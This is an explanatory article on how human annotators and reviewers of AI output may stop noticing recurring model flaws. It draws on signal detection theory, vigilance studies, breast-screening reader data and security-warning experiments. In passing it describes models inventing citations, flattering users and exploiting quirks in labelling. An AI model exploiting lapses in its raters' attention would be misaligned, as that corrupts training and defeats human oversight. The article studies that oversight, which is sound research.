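# Habituation of human raters and overseers to recurring AI flaws

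## Raters, recurring flaws and how sensitivity is measured

Habituation of human raters to recurring AI flaws is a suspected weakening of people's response to faults that an AI system keeps producing. Three groups are at risk. Annotators compare a language model's answers and record which they prefer, and developers then train the model on those records. Red-teamers look for failures, often before a model's release, by writing prompts that may draw out dangerous, false or offensive answers. Reviewers check an output before anyone uses it, such as an editor reading a machine-drafted article, or approve an action before an AI agent carries it out, such as a programmer allowing an agent to delete a directory.

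A recurring flaw is a fault of one kind that a model produces repeatedly. For example, a model may invent citations, giving plausible authors, a journal and a year for an article that doesn't exist. It may also flatter the user, which researchers call sycophancy, by praising a weak business plan or abandoning a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Verbal tics, such as complimenting the question at the start of every reply, are milder. How well people catch excessive praise is harder to measure than how well they catch invented citations, because no search can settle whether praise was excessive in the way a library search can settle whether an article exists.

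Such flaws can be common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how often language models made things up in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text. GPT-3 did so in 41% of its answers, and its successor InstructGPT in 21%. Both models are old, but the figures give an idea of how often a rater can meet the same flaw.

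### From labels to a reward model

Flaws that annotators let pass can affect a model because developers train it on annotators' choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, known as RLHF. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and collect people's choices between its answers to the same prompt. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, r. They usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so only the gap between the two scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Finally, developers train the language model towards answers that score highly. Suppose two answers differ only in that one contains an invented citation. If annotators choose the clean answer 80% of the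 time, the fitted gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If they later choose it only 60% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.41, which removes most of the penalty for inventing citations.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them, so a single overlooked fault can enter the training data eight times. The contractors also rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and recorded whether it had particular faults, such as made-up content. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This much disagreement is normal, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports it even among labellers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent. The same paper warns that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks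 of the labelling process, which would include labellers no longer noticing a fault.

Developers still use human comparisons to train AI models. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. AI systems now supply part of the feedback, though Lambert finds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that these methods depend on annotators' judgements in much the same way.

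The material annotators judge changes while they work, which bears on habituation. Firms that supply annotators typically deliver the work in weekly batches, over six weeks in Lambert's example, and developers want comparisons of answers from the current version of the model. Lambert also lists how repetitive labelling shifts labellers' own preferences as an open question in the field.

### Habituation and its three signs

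*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) defines habituation as a decline in responding to a repeated stimulus. The standard definition, written by Rankin and colleagues in 2009 and quoted in *Habituation to pain*, adds that the decline must not come from tired muscles or from sense organs that have stopped responding. For raters, the main thing to exclude is ordinary tiredness, since someone who flags fewer faults at five o'clock than at nine may just be tired. Three signs help to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

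Habituation is specific to the repeated stimulus. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which rats had learned to switch on a light at the front of their chamber. In an hour-long test, their responses switched on the front light for the first thirty minutes and a rear light for the next thirty. Responding fell steeply in the first half hour and rose again after the light moved. If the rats had just been tired, their responding would have kept falling. Similarly, a rater habituated to invented citations would let them through but still catch a wrong date.

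The response also recovers, at least partly, after a pause. This alone is weak evidence of habituation, since rest cures tiredness too, but the pattern of recovery is stronger evidence. In the list of regularities that Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues set out to model, faster repetition brings a quicker decline but also a quicker recovery, whereas one would expect harder work to leave a person tired for longer. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the decline sets in sooner each time, and some effects last for days or weeks. If an annotator took an hour to stop reacting to a verbal tic in the first week but takes ten minutes on a Monday morning in the fourth, fatigue is a very unlikely explanation.

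The remaining sign is dishabituation, the return of the old response after something new appears. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* reports a test on fruit flies. The experimenters repeated an odour until the flies stopped jumping at it, shook them mechanically for 75 seconds, then tried the odour again. When the repetitions had been a minute or more apart, the shaken flies jumped more than flies that had only rested. At shorter intervals the shaking made little difference, which suggested fatigue rather than habituation. The test can fail even when habituation is likely. Adults in *Auditory habituation to simple tones* responded less and less to a repeated tone and more strongly to a new one, but their response to the old tone did not then recover. The new tone differed only in pitch and may have been too similar to the old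 one to restore the response.

Other regularities on the same list may also apply to raters of AI work. Responses fade faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones, and may not fade at all to very intense ones. The decline also partly extends to similar stimuli. If raters behave this way, they should stop noticing verbal tics long before they stop noticing instructions for making a poison, and those used to invented citations may grow slower to spot invented quotations. It is far from certain that they do, because the evidence comes mostly from reflexes and simple responses, while a rater has to read an answer, sometimes look things up, and weigh one quality against another.

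### Sensitivity and criterion

Counting missed flaws doesn't explain why people miss them. Signal detection theory splits performance into two parts. It assumes that every output gives the rater some amount of evidence of a flaw. Sound outputs can look suspicious and flawed ones can look fine, so the amounts form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for flawed outputs further up the scale. The rater flags any output whose evidence exceeds a certain cutoff. Flagging a flawed output is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate, or catch rate, is the share of flawed outputs that the rater flags.

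Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a higher value means that the rater wants more evidence before flagging. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Suppose a rater catches 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. Some weeks later, the rater's catch rate has dropped to 60%. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

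| Rater | Catch rate | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Flags less | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Sees less | 60% | 10% | 1.54 | 0.51 |
| Skips a quarter of the outputs | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

If false alarms have dropped to 3%, the rater tells flawed outputs from sound ones as well as before and has only become more reluctant to flag. If they have stayed at 10%, the rater has become worse at telling the two apart. In that case c also rises, to 0.51, even though the rater flags sound outputs as readily as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves and that midpoint has moved. Had c stayed at 0.22 while d′ fell to 1.54, the rater would have caught 71% of the flaws and raised false alarms on 16% of the sound outputs. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) associates this pattern of fewer catches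 and more false alarms with a pure loss of sensitivity.

The last row describes a rater who approves every fourth output without reading it and judges the rest as well as on the first day. Hits and false alarms both fall by a quarter, which the formulas register as duller perception and a stricter standard, though neither has changed. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research on why people catch less as a watch goes on, stress that the two measures cannot easily distinguish this kind of inattention from real changes in d′ and c. Records of how long the rater had each output open would help tell them apart.

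The same review recounts an exchange at a 1961 symposium. A participant reported that observers with a day's practice made more correct detections and fewer false ones, and took this to mean that they had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed, saying that practice had moved the two curves further apart. A stricter observer would have made fewer detections of both kinds. Repetition can therefore raise d′ as well as lower it, so researchers who test only for a loss of sensitivity may miss a gain.

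The method fails when false alarms are too rare. Suppose a rater starts at 80% hits and 0.5% false alarms, or one false alarm in 200 sound outputs. If the hit rate falls to 60% only because the criterion has risen, false alarms should fall to about 0.08%, or one in nearly 1,300. An ordinary sample would be too small to show the difference, and Skinner and Giesbrecht argue that much research on long watches has this defect. Klein and Feltmate repeat the 1970 advice of Swets and Kristofferson to use tasks hard enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2 and false alarms above 2%. Asking raters how sure they are also helps, because each confidence level serves as a separate cutoff and gives another pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

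When annotators choose between two answers that differ only in that one has a flaw, a general reluctance to flag cannot lower their score, because they have to pick one. Signal detection theory predicts that they will choose correctly with a probability equal to the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2, which is 93% for a d′ of 2.12 and 86% for a d′ of 1.54. But real answers also differ in clarity, length and tone, so an annotator may notice an invented citation and still prefer the answer that contains it. The recorded choice would be the same if the annotator had not noticed the flaw. Yes-or-no boxes for particular faults, like those Ouyang and colleagues used, are one way to find out whether the annotator noticed.

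Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which outputs are flawed. Researchers can check whether a citation is invented, but they can identify flattery only by asking other people to judge it. When those people disagree on a quarter of cases, some of a rater's "misses" are just differences of opinion.

### Rival explanations of a falling catch rate

The number of flags can fall even when a rater's catch rate stays the same. If 41% of 1,000 outputs contain made-up content, the rater from the example above, with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, raises 387 flags. If the share of flawed outputs drops to 21%, as it did between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the same rater raises 247 flags, a fall of more than a third.

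Where the catch rate itself has fallen, habituation is one of at least six candidates.

| Explanation | Data that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Tiredness | The rater misses more faults of every kind, unfamiliar ones included. The fall follows hours worked and lifts after rest. |
| Habituation | The rater misses more of the repeated fault and still catches others. At equal hours, the fall follows the number of times the rater has met that fault. |
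| A moved criterion | False alarms fall along with the catch rate, and d′ stays level. |
| Rarity | The catch rate drops when flawed outputs become scarce and climbs when they become common again, however familiar the fault. |
| Reasonable trust | The rater spends less time on the kinds of output that have proved reliable and keeps checking the risky ones. Checking picks up when errors do. |
| A changed model | The rater does as well as ever on old outputs that come round again unannounced. Only flaws in newer outputs slip past. |

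These explanations overlap. A shift in criterion describes the rater's behavior but not its cause, which might be a supervisor's complaint about needless flags, a scarcity of flaws, or trust. Scarcity is a plausible cause. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which the share of displays with a target ranged from 2% to 36%, and both hits and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Habituation could in principle affect either sensitivity or the criterion. A rater might stop noticing the verbal tic, or might notice it every time but no longer think it worth flagging.

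Trust in an agent is not necessarily a failing. A reviewer who has approved 500 harmless file edits in a row has learned something true about the agent, and may be right to give the next edit less scrutiny. That depends on how much harm a missed error would do, which neither d′ nor c measures. It is therefore useful to compare how reviewers handle minor and serious errors. A reviewer who lets spelling errors through but still stops a dangerous deletion is allocating attention sensibly, while one who misses both has a problem, whatever its cause.

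When a rater catches fewer flaws over time, the easiest alternative to habituation to rule out is a change in the model. Whoever runs the project can mix a few dozen outputs from the first week into the sixth week's queue. If the rater still catches the flaws in them, the flaws in newer outputs have become harder to spot and the rater's sensitivity has not declined. If the rater misses them, the model's improvement cannot fully explain the drop. However, the rater may remember some of the old outputs and so do better on them than on new ones.

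Tiredness and habituation are harder to separate in ordinary work, because hours on the job and encounters with the flaw increase together. An experimenter can separate them by having two groups work the same hours on outputs with the same share of flaws. Nearly all the flaws one group sees are invented citations, while the other group sees many kinds. Both groups then judge the same mixed set. If the group that saw mostly citation flaws now misses more invented citations than the other group does, but no more of the other flaws, repetition caused the difference. The test set must be fairly large. With 50 flawed and 100 sound outputs at each measurement, a fall in hits from 80% to 60% is only slightly more than twice its standard error, as is a fall in false alarms from 10% to 3%.

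## Time on task and the vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar observers on anti-submarine patrols missed more submarines the longer they were on watch, although they were well trained and had every reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His experiments, published in 1948, were the first systematic laboratory work on the vigilance decrement, a fall in the catch rate over a period of continuous monitoring.

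*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a task in which volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face, one step a second. Twelve times in twenty minutes, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. People who took the break recovered completely. A telephone call after an hour, urging the watcher to try harder, also improved accuracy sharply. Klein and Feltmate attribute this to the interruption, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

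The vigilance decrement is mainly evidence about time on task, not about habituation to a flaw. Habituation was among the early explanations of Mackworth's result, and the recovery in performance after a telephone rang looks like dishabituation. But the volunteers saw the ordinary movement over and over and the skip only rarely, so if they habituated to anything, it was to the harmless background. A rater of AI answers may see the flaw itself over and over.

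### Why people catch less as a watch goes on

According to the depletion account, monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it can recover, so harder tasks should produce a steeper decline in vigilance. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite several experiments that found this, and one in which lack of sleep made the decline worse.

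The same review cites evidence for nearly the opposite view, that monitoring gives people too little to do. They get bored, carry on mechanically and start thinking about something else. In some experiments, people reported more stray thoughts as the task went on, and performed better when researchers made the task more varied or engaging. One experiment found a marked decline in performance under light and heavy mental loads but none under a moderate load. This would reconcile the two accounts, but the result has not always been replicated. Other theories do not rely on a shrinking supply of attention. People may have as much attention as before but lose control over where it goes, or they may unconsciously weigh the value of carrying on against whatever else they could be doing.

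A decline can also occur without any failure of attention. People who start a watch expecting more targets than there are will report too many at first, then fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this. Observers reported more targets than had appeared early in a session, and their reports then fell towards one per target. On this view, the decline is a fairly sensible change of strategy.

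### The dispute over sensitivity and criterion

Sensitivity (d′) should fall if attention runs out, whereas the criterion (c) should rise and d′ should stay the same if people learn to expect fewer targets. Researchers have disagreed about which happens since 1963, when one team found a stricter criterion and another found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s, most evidence favored a change in criterion. Sensitivity seemed to fall only when items came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Then a 1995 meta-analysis found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions, including many with slower and easier tasks.

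In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this loss was only apparent, because the tasks produced too few false alarms to reveal a stricter criterion. As Klein and Feltmate recount, they asked people to watch a series of words for four-legged animals. For one group they added decoys, which were creatures without four legs. The decoys appeared as often as the targets and drew more false alarms than household objects did. d′ appeared to fall when all the words were counted, but when only targets and decoys were counted, it held steady and the criterion rose. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that Thomson's team had misread earlier research and drawn its conclusion from an untypical task. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can produce a spurious loss, but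 think this doesn't justify rejecting sensitivity loss in every kind of task.

Skinner and Giesbrecht proposed a task that produces a decrement within minutes, so that researchers can measure it several times in one session. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues tested it on 56 people in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (2025). Participants watched a stream of grey images, most of them shown for 800 milliseconds, and pressed a key whenever one stayed up for 1,200 milliseconds. These targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream, and every participant did all three versions. The catch rate and d′ fell over time, and c rose. Modest differences in target frequency did not remove the decline.

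In this design, participants did nothing when an image was short, so someone who had stopped looking left the same record as someone who had looked and decided not to press. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, therefore asked participants to judge every image as short or long, so that someone who had stopped looking left a blank. The criterion again rose over time, but d′ showed no significant change. Blanks also became more common, but not by enough to explain the shift in criterion. The images lasted longer than in the first experiment (1,640 or 2,040 milliseconds), so the extra key press may not fully explain the difference in results.

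Researchers can also identify lapses by varying how obvious the target is. People whose sensitivity has declined still catch the most obvious targets, whereas people who aren't paying attention miss some of those too. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* applied this approach to existing data from 553 people and attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and more lapses. An online experiment with 129 people, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found strong evidence for both and only weak evidence of lost sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, reached much the same conclusion in a preregistered replication, whose methods the researchers had fixed in advance. On present evidence, people who catch fewer targets late in a session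 have mostly become more reluctant to report them or briefly stopped paying attention, rather than lost the ability to tell targets from non-targets.

### A million mammograms

All these experiments used artificial tasks in which a miss harmed nobody. Breast screening is a much better test because the readers are experts, the misses matter, and follow-up eventually shows who had cancer. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of about 35 women. The trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as highly skilled, pressurised, repetitive and "frequently intellectually unchallenging", a description many people who label AI output would recognise.

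Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that if attention fades during a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be least attentive for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader should make it more likely that at least one of them is fresh for each woman. In a trial at 46 screening centres, software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial included 1,194,147 women, enough to detect a difference of one extra cancer per 2,000. Opposite orders made no difference to detection, and readers found cancer in 0.88% of women in one group and 0.87% in the other. If the readers' attention had faded at different points, those using opposite orders should also have disagreed more often, but they did not.

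Unexpectedly, individual readers in the trial recalled a smaller share of women over the first 40 cases of a batch, falling from 6.4% at the first position to 4.6% at the fortieth, without finding fewer cancers. However, 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, and a decline in cancer detection might need longer to appear.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the same trial's data to study longer spells of reading. Readers often go straight from one batch to the next, so the researchers joined batches separated by less than 20 minutes without a decision. To measure misses, they also counted cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and 360 readers.

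Cancer detection did not fall significantly over 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours. But the recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the drop from the first rate to the last would mean 28,400 fewer recalls a year. Readers also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per woman at the start to 55.1 seconds at the 200th.

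Breaks partly undid the change. After at least eight hours away, readers recalled about 5% of women at first and 3.5% by the 200th case. When the researchers counted every break of 20 minutes or more, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% over a session. Reading times followed the same pattern and were longest at the start of the working day.

Recall rates and reading times fell whether readers worked forwards or backwards through the list. In half of the trial, one reader worked in each direction, so the women at the front for the first reader were at the back for the second. Harder cases at the front of the list therefore cannot explain the pattern. The researchers also compared only sessions above a given length and found the same decline for every length they tried, so the pattern did not arise because quick, decisive readers chose to do the longest sessions.

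Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the result to a shift in the readers' criterion, because the criterion measure c rose over a session while sensitivity, d′, did not change detectably. They borrow a model of visual search with two thresholds, one for how long to keep searching an image and one for how suspicious a patch must look before the reader reports it. In their account, readers stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence as the session goes on. This may do little harm among English readers because they start out recalling women with only minimal signs of cancer, and most of the women they later stop recalling are healthy.

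The finding of no decline is less precise than the size of the study suggests. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. A stricter criterion for recall should lower detection in any case. Readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of the day and 3.5% after the 90th case. Signal detection theory predicts that a reader who caught 80% of cancers and made that change purely by becoming stricter would then catch 76%. The English data are consistent with a loss of that size.

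### The Norwegian readings

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) did find a loss in Norway, where 148 radiologists made 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women. As in the English study, two radiologists read every examination. Between the 10th and the 200th position in a batch, true positives fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings and false positives from 5.4% to 3.9%, so radiologists flagged about a tenth fewer cancers and more than a quarter fewer healthy women. The loss of cancers is close to the English central estimate, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do.

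The study calls this a decrease in the radiologists' sensitivity, but in medicine "sensitivity" means the catch rate. The first two columns of figures below are the study's estimates, and the other two are calculated from them using the formulas for d′ and c.

| Position in the batch | Catch rate | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
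| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Over 300 cases, d′ barely changes while c more than doubles, which fits the English interpretation very well. The catch rates are probably too high, because a cancer counted as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. The data exclude cancers that both radiologists missed and that surfaced between screenings.

In Norway, where no lists were reversed, radiologists found almost twice as many cancers per reading in the first three positions as after the 66th. This was apparently because colleagues had sometimes alerted them to suspicious cases, which they then read first. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their adjusted estimates, but some of the bias may remain.

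Norwegian radiologists also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds on the 10th case in a batch to 23 seconds on the 150th, and the study attributes about 17% of the fall in true positives to the shorter reading times. Accuracy may fall sooner when the images are more demanding. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a study of readers learning to interpret a short form of MRI scan, found that overall accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans, possibly because each scan contains more images than a mammogram.

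### From the clinic to annotation

Unlike a skipped step on Mackworth's clock, a mammogram stays visible, so a reader whose mind wanders for ten seconds can look again. Klein and Feltmate report that Broadbent had concluded decades earlier that detections do not decline when signals persist. Readers also set their own pace and choose their own breaks, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that control over the pace helps. Pace probably matters for airport screeners too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 screeners in which performance declined only when bags came quickly.

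An answer stays open until the annotator submits a judgement, and someone working from a weekly batch can usually take a break when they want one. A quota or payment per item would take away some of that freedom in practice. Watching an AI agent's actions scroll past in real time is much more like watching radar than annotation is.

Expertise is harder to compare. English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal. This may be why they can hurry without missing much. An experienced annotator may recognise flattery almost as fast, but must search to find out whether a plausible-looking article exists. An annotator who cuts the time per answer by a quarter, as the English readers did, may well do so by skipping the search.

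Real stakes might keep readers alert, and Hemmerich and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the English result. But stakes alone can't be enough, since the wartime radar observers had them too, and the same review cites declines among people supervising self-driving cars in realistic conditions. For annotators, the stakes are usually remote, because they don't see anyone harmed by a mistake in one label among many thousands.

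Annotation probably falls furthest short of mammography screening in the feedback it gives. English mammogram readers take a test set every year and compare their results with those of their peers, and their centres hold monthly reviews of cancers that surfaced between screenings. An annotator who passes an invented citation may never hear about it unless the project checks. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement, so this difference may matter a good deal, but no one has separated the effect of feedback from that of expertise or self-pacing in the mammography data.

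Even if annotators behaved exactly like the Norwegian radiologists, the same shift would be a worse trade-off for them. Between the 10th and the 200th case, the radiologists avoided nearly 40 false positives for each additional cancer they failed to flag, because healthy women vastly outnumber women with cancer. If 21% of outputs contained made-up content, as InstructGPT's did, the same changes in catch rate and false-alarm rate would let through eight more flawed answers per 1,000 outputs and avoid only eleven false alarms.

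## Repeated warnings and alerts

Computer users and doctors repeatedly see the signals they should react to, unlike radar observers and mammogram readers. Browsers and phones display the same few security warnings year after year, and a family doctor can receive several thousand alerts a year from medical records software.

### How repetition weakens a response

Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed in *Habituation* that a repeated stimulus sets off two processes in the nervous system. Habituation weakens the response and sensitization strengthens it, and behavior depends on the balance between them. Their evidence came from a leg reflex in cats with severed spinal cords and from rats startled by sounds.

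Poon and Young (2006) describe this dual-process theory in *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*. Habituation takes place in the nerve pathway from stimulus to response. Each signal weakens the connections along the pathway, which recover once the stimulus stops. Sensitisation takes place in a separate "state system", which sets the animal's general level of arousal. A stimulus that excites this system can make the animal respond more strongly for a while, even to other stimuli. According to *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches*, sensitisation, where it occurs, prevails at first and habituation later. A rat may therefore jump higher at the second or third loud noise than at the first before it begins to ignore the noise. A faint sound hardly arouses the rat, so its response only fades. If raters work the same way,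 an annotator who sees instructions for building a bomb should be quicker for a while to flag flaws of every kind.

According to the theory, dishabituation also occurs because of arousal. A new stimulus raises arousal, which strengthens the response to the old stimulus even though the pathway is as weak as before. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, tested this by playing 24 students ten identical tones about 14 seconds apart, then one of a different pitch, then the original tone again. They measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. After the odd tone, both the response to the original tone and the general level of arousal went up, but the sizes of the two increases were not significantly correlated across students. The correlation was 0.21 when the students only listened and 0.17 when they had to count the tones. Steiner and Barry conclude that the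 odd tone interrupts habituation instead of adding arousal on top of it. With only 24 students, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

Their result fits an older theory by Sokolov, in which the brain keeps a model of the repeated stimulus and reacts when something doesn't match it. In a third theory, by Wagner, a familiar setting can come to predict the stimulus and so weaken the response to it, as *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior* (2026) explains. If Wagner is right, a rater who no longer notices a tic in one labelling tool might notice it again in another. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues observe that researchers agree on the regularities of habituation but have never systematically compared the three theories.

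The students' responses were larger when they had to count the tones, but the responses still declined. Telling raters to look out for a flaw may therefore slow habituation without preventing it.

### Five days of security warnings

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. The experiment lasted a single session, so it could not test whether attention recovers overnight. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, repeated the scans on five consecutive days while tracking eye movements.

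The 15 participants, all in their twenties or just under, saw 260 images a day for three seconds each and rated how serious the content was. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty appeared just as often but looked different each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The remaining images were ordinary software screens, some new each day, which gave the researchers a baseline for separating habituation from tiredness.

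The average number of fixations (places where the eyes came to rest) per image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the average fell by about a quarter of a fixation each time a warning reappeared, or three quarters over the four showings. Participants regained 0.37 of a fixation overnight, about half the day's loss, so the decline built up over the week. Activity in the brain's visual areas also recovered between days at first, but not reliably by the fifth. The first report of the experiment, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), describes a steep drop at the second exposure, as in the single-session study.

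Changing the warnings slowed the loss of attention. Participants made 0.31 fewer fixations each time they saw an unchanged warning again, and 0.20 fewer each time they saw a changing one. Tiredness cannot easily explain the difference, because both kinds appeared in the same sessions in random order. Overnight, however, attention recovered by about the same amount for both kinds.

People can look at a warning less without judging it worse, because they need fewer glances to rate one they recognise. Vance and colleagues report that the participants in the scanner still rated 99.8% of the images, and rated the warnings as more serious than the ordinary screens. Looking less would matter if they missed something new in a familiar warning. The same researchers describe an online experiment from 2013 in which only 14% of users immediately noticed that the text of a familiar dialog box had changed.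 A follow-up found that showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

### Three weeks of app permissions

To find out whether people also act less safely, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students that it had nothing to do with the research team. The students had to install three apps every weekday for three weeks and rank them. Before each download, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were not: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording through the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The instructions forbade installing any app that requested any of those four, and the students had to pass a quiz on the list before they started.

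Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part on at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, far fewer than in the scanner. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 contained a forbidden permission. The warning always had the same design for 55 students. For the other 47, the store varied it at random among 16 designs, half of them animated, over the three weeks.

Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end, the students with the fixed design refused 55% and those with the changing design refused 76%. Each additional warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one, which adds up over some 70 warnings. Students were also more likely to refuse after a day or more without warnings. Such a pause doubled the estimated odds of a refusal, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a much smaller effect.

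Students who installed a risky app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation but reply that it applies equally to both groups. The reply is a good one because a new design carries no information about danger, so students who had learned to dismiss the warnings would have had no reason to start heeding them when the box turned red. Learned harmlessness could account for the whole 11-point fall in the group with the changing design, but not for the additional 21 points in the other group.

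Habit could explain part of that remainder. In an appendix, Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, a learned act triggered automatically by a cue, such as pressing "install" as soon as a box appears. An unfamiliar box could interrupt the habit as well as revive attention, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't separate a loss of sensitivity (d′) from a shift in criterion (c), because the analysis covers only risky apps and so has no false alarms to compare with the refusals. Some students may have overlooked the line about the credit card, and others may have read it and gone ahead. When asked afterwards how much each permission had concerned them, the students rated the forbidden ones 6.0 out of 7 on average and the harmless ones 2.0, so they had not come to think the forbidden permissions harmless.

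Habituation can also spread to warnings that people have never seen. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notification, and the researchers attribute it to that resemblance, not to fatigue. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. Giving warnings a distinct look, or making people respond to them in a different way, reduced the spread. According to the paper, habituation can spread even when people can tell a warning from a notification, because it happens without their awareness.

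### Doctors who override alerts

Medical software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies and reminds them of care that is due, such as a vaccination. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, according to an earlier review that Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two ideas. Ancker and colleagues used the same data to test both cognitive overload (doctors have too much information to sort through) and desensitisation (they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often).

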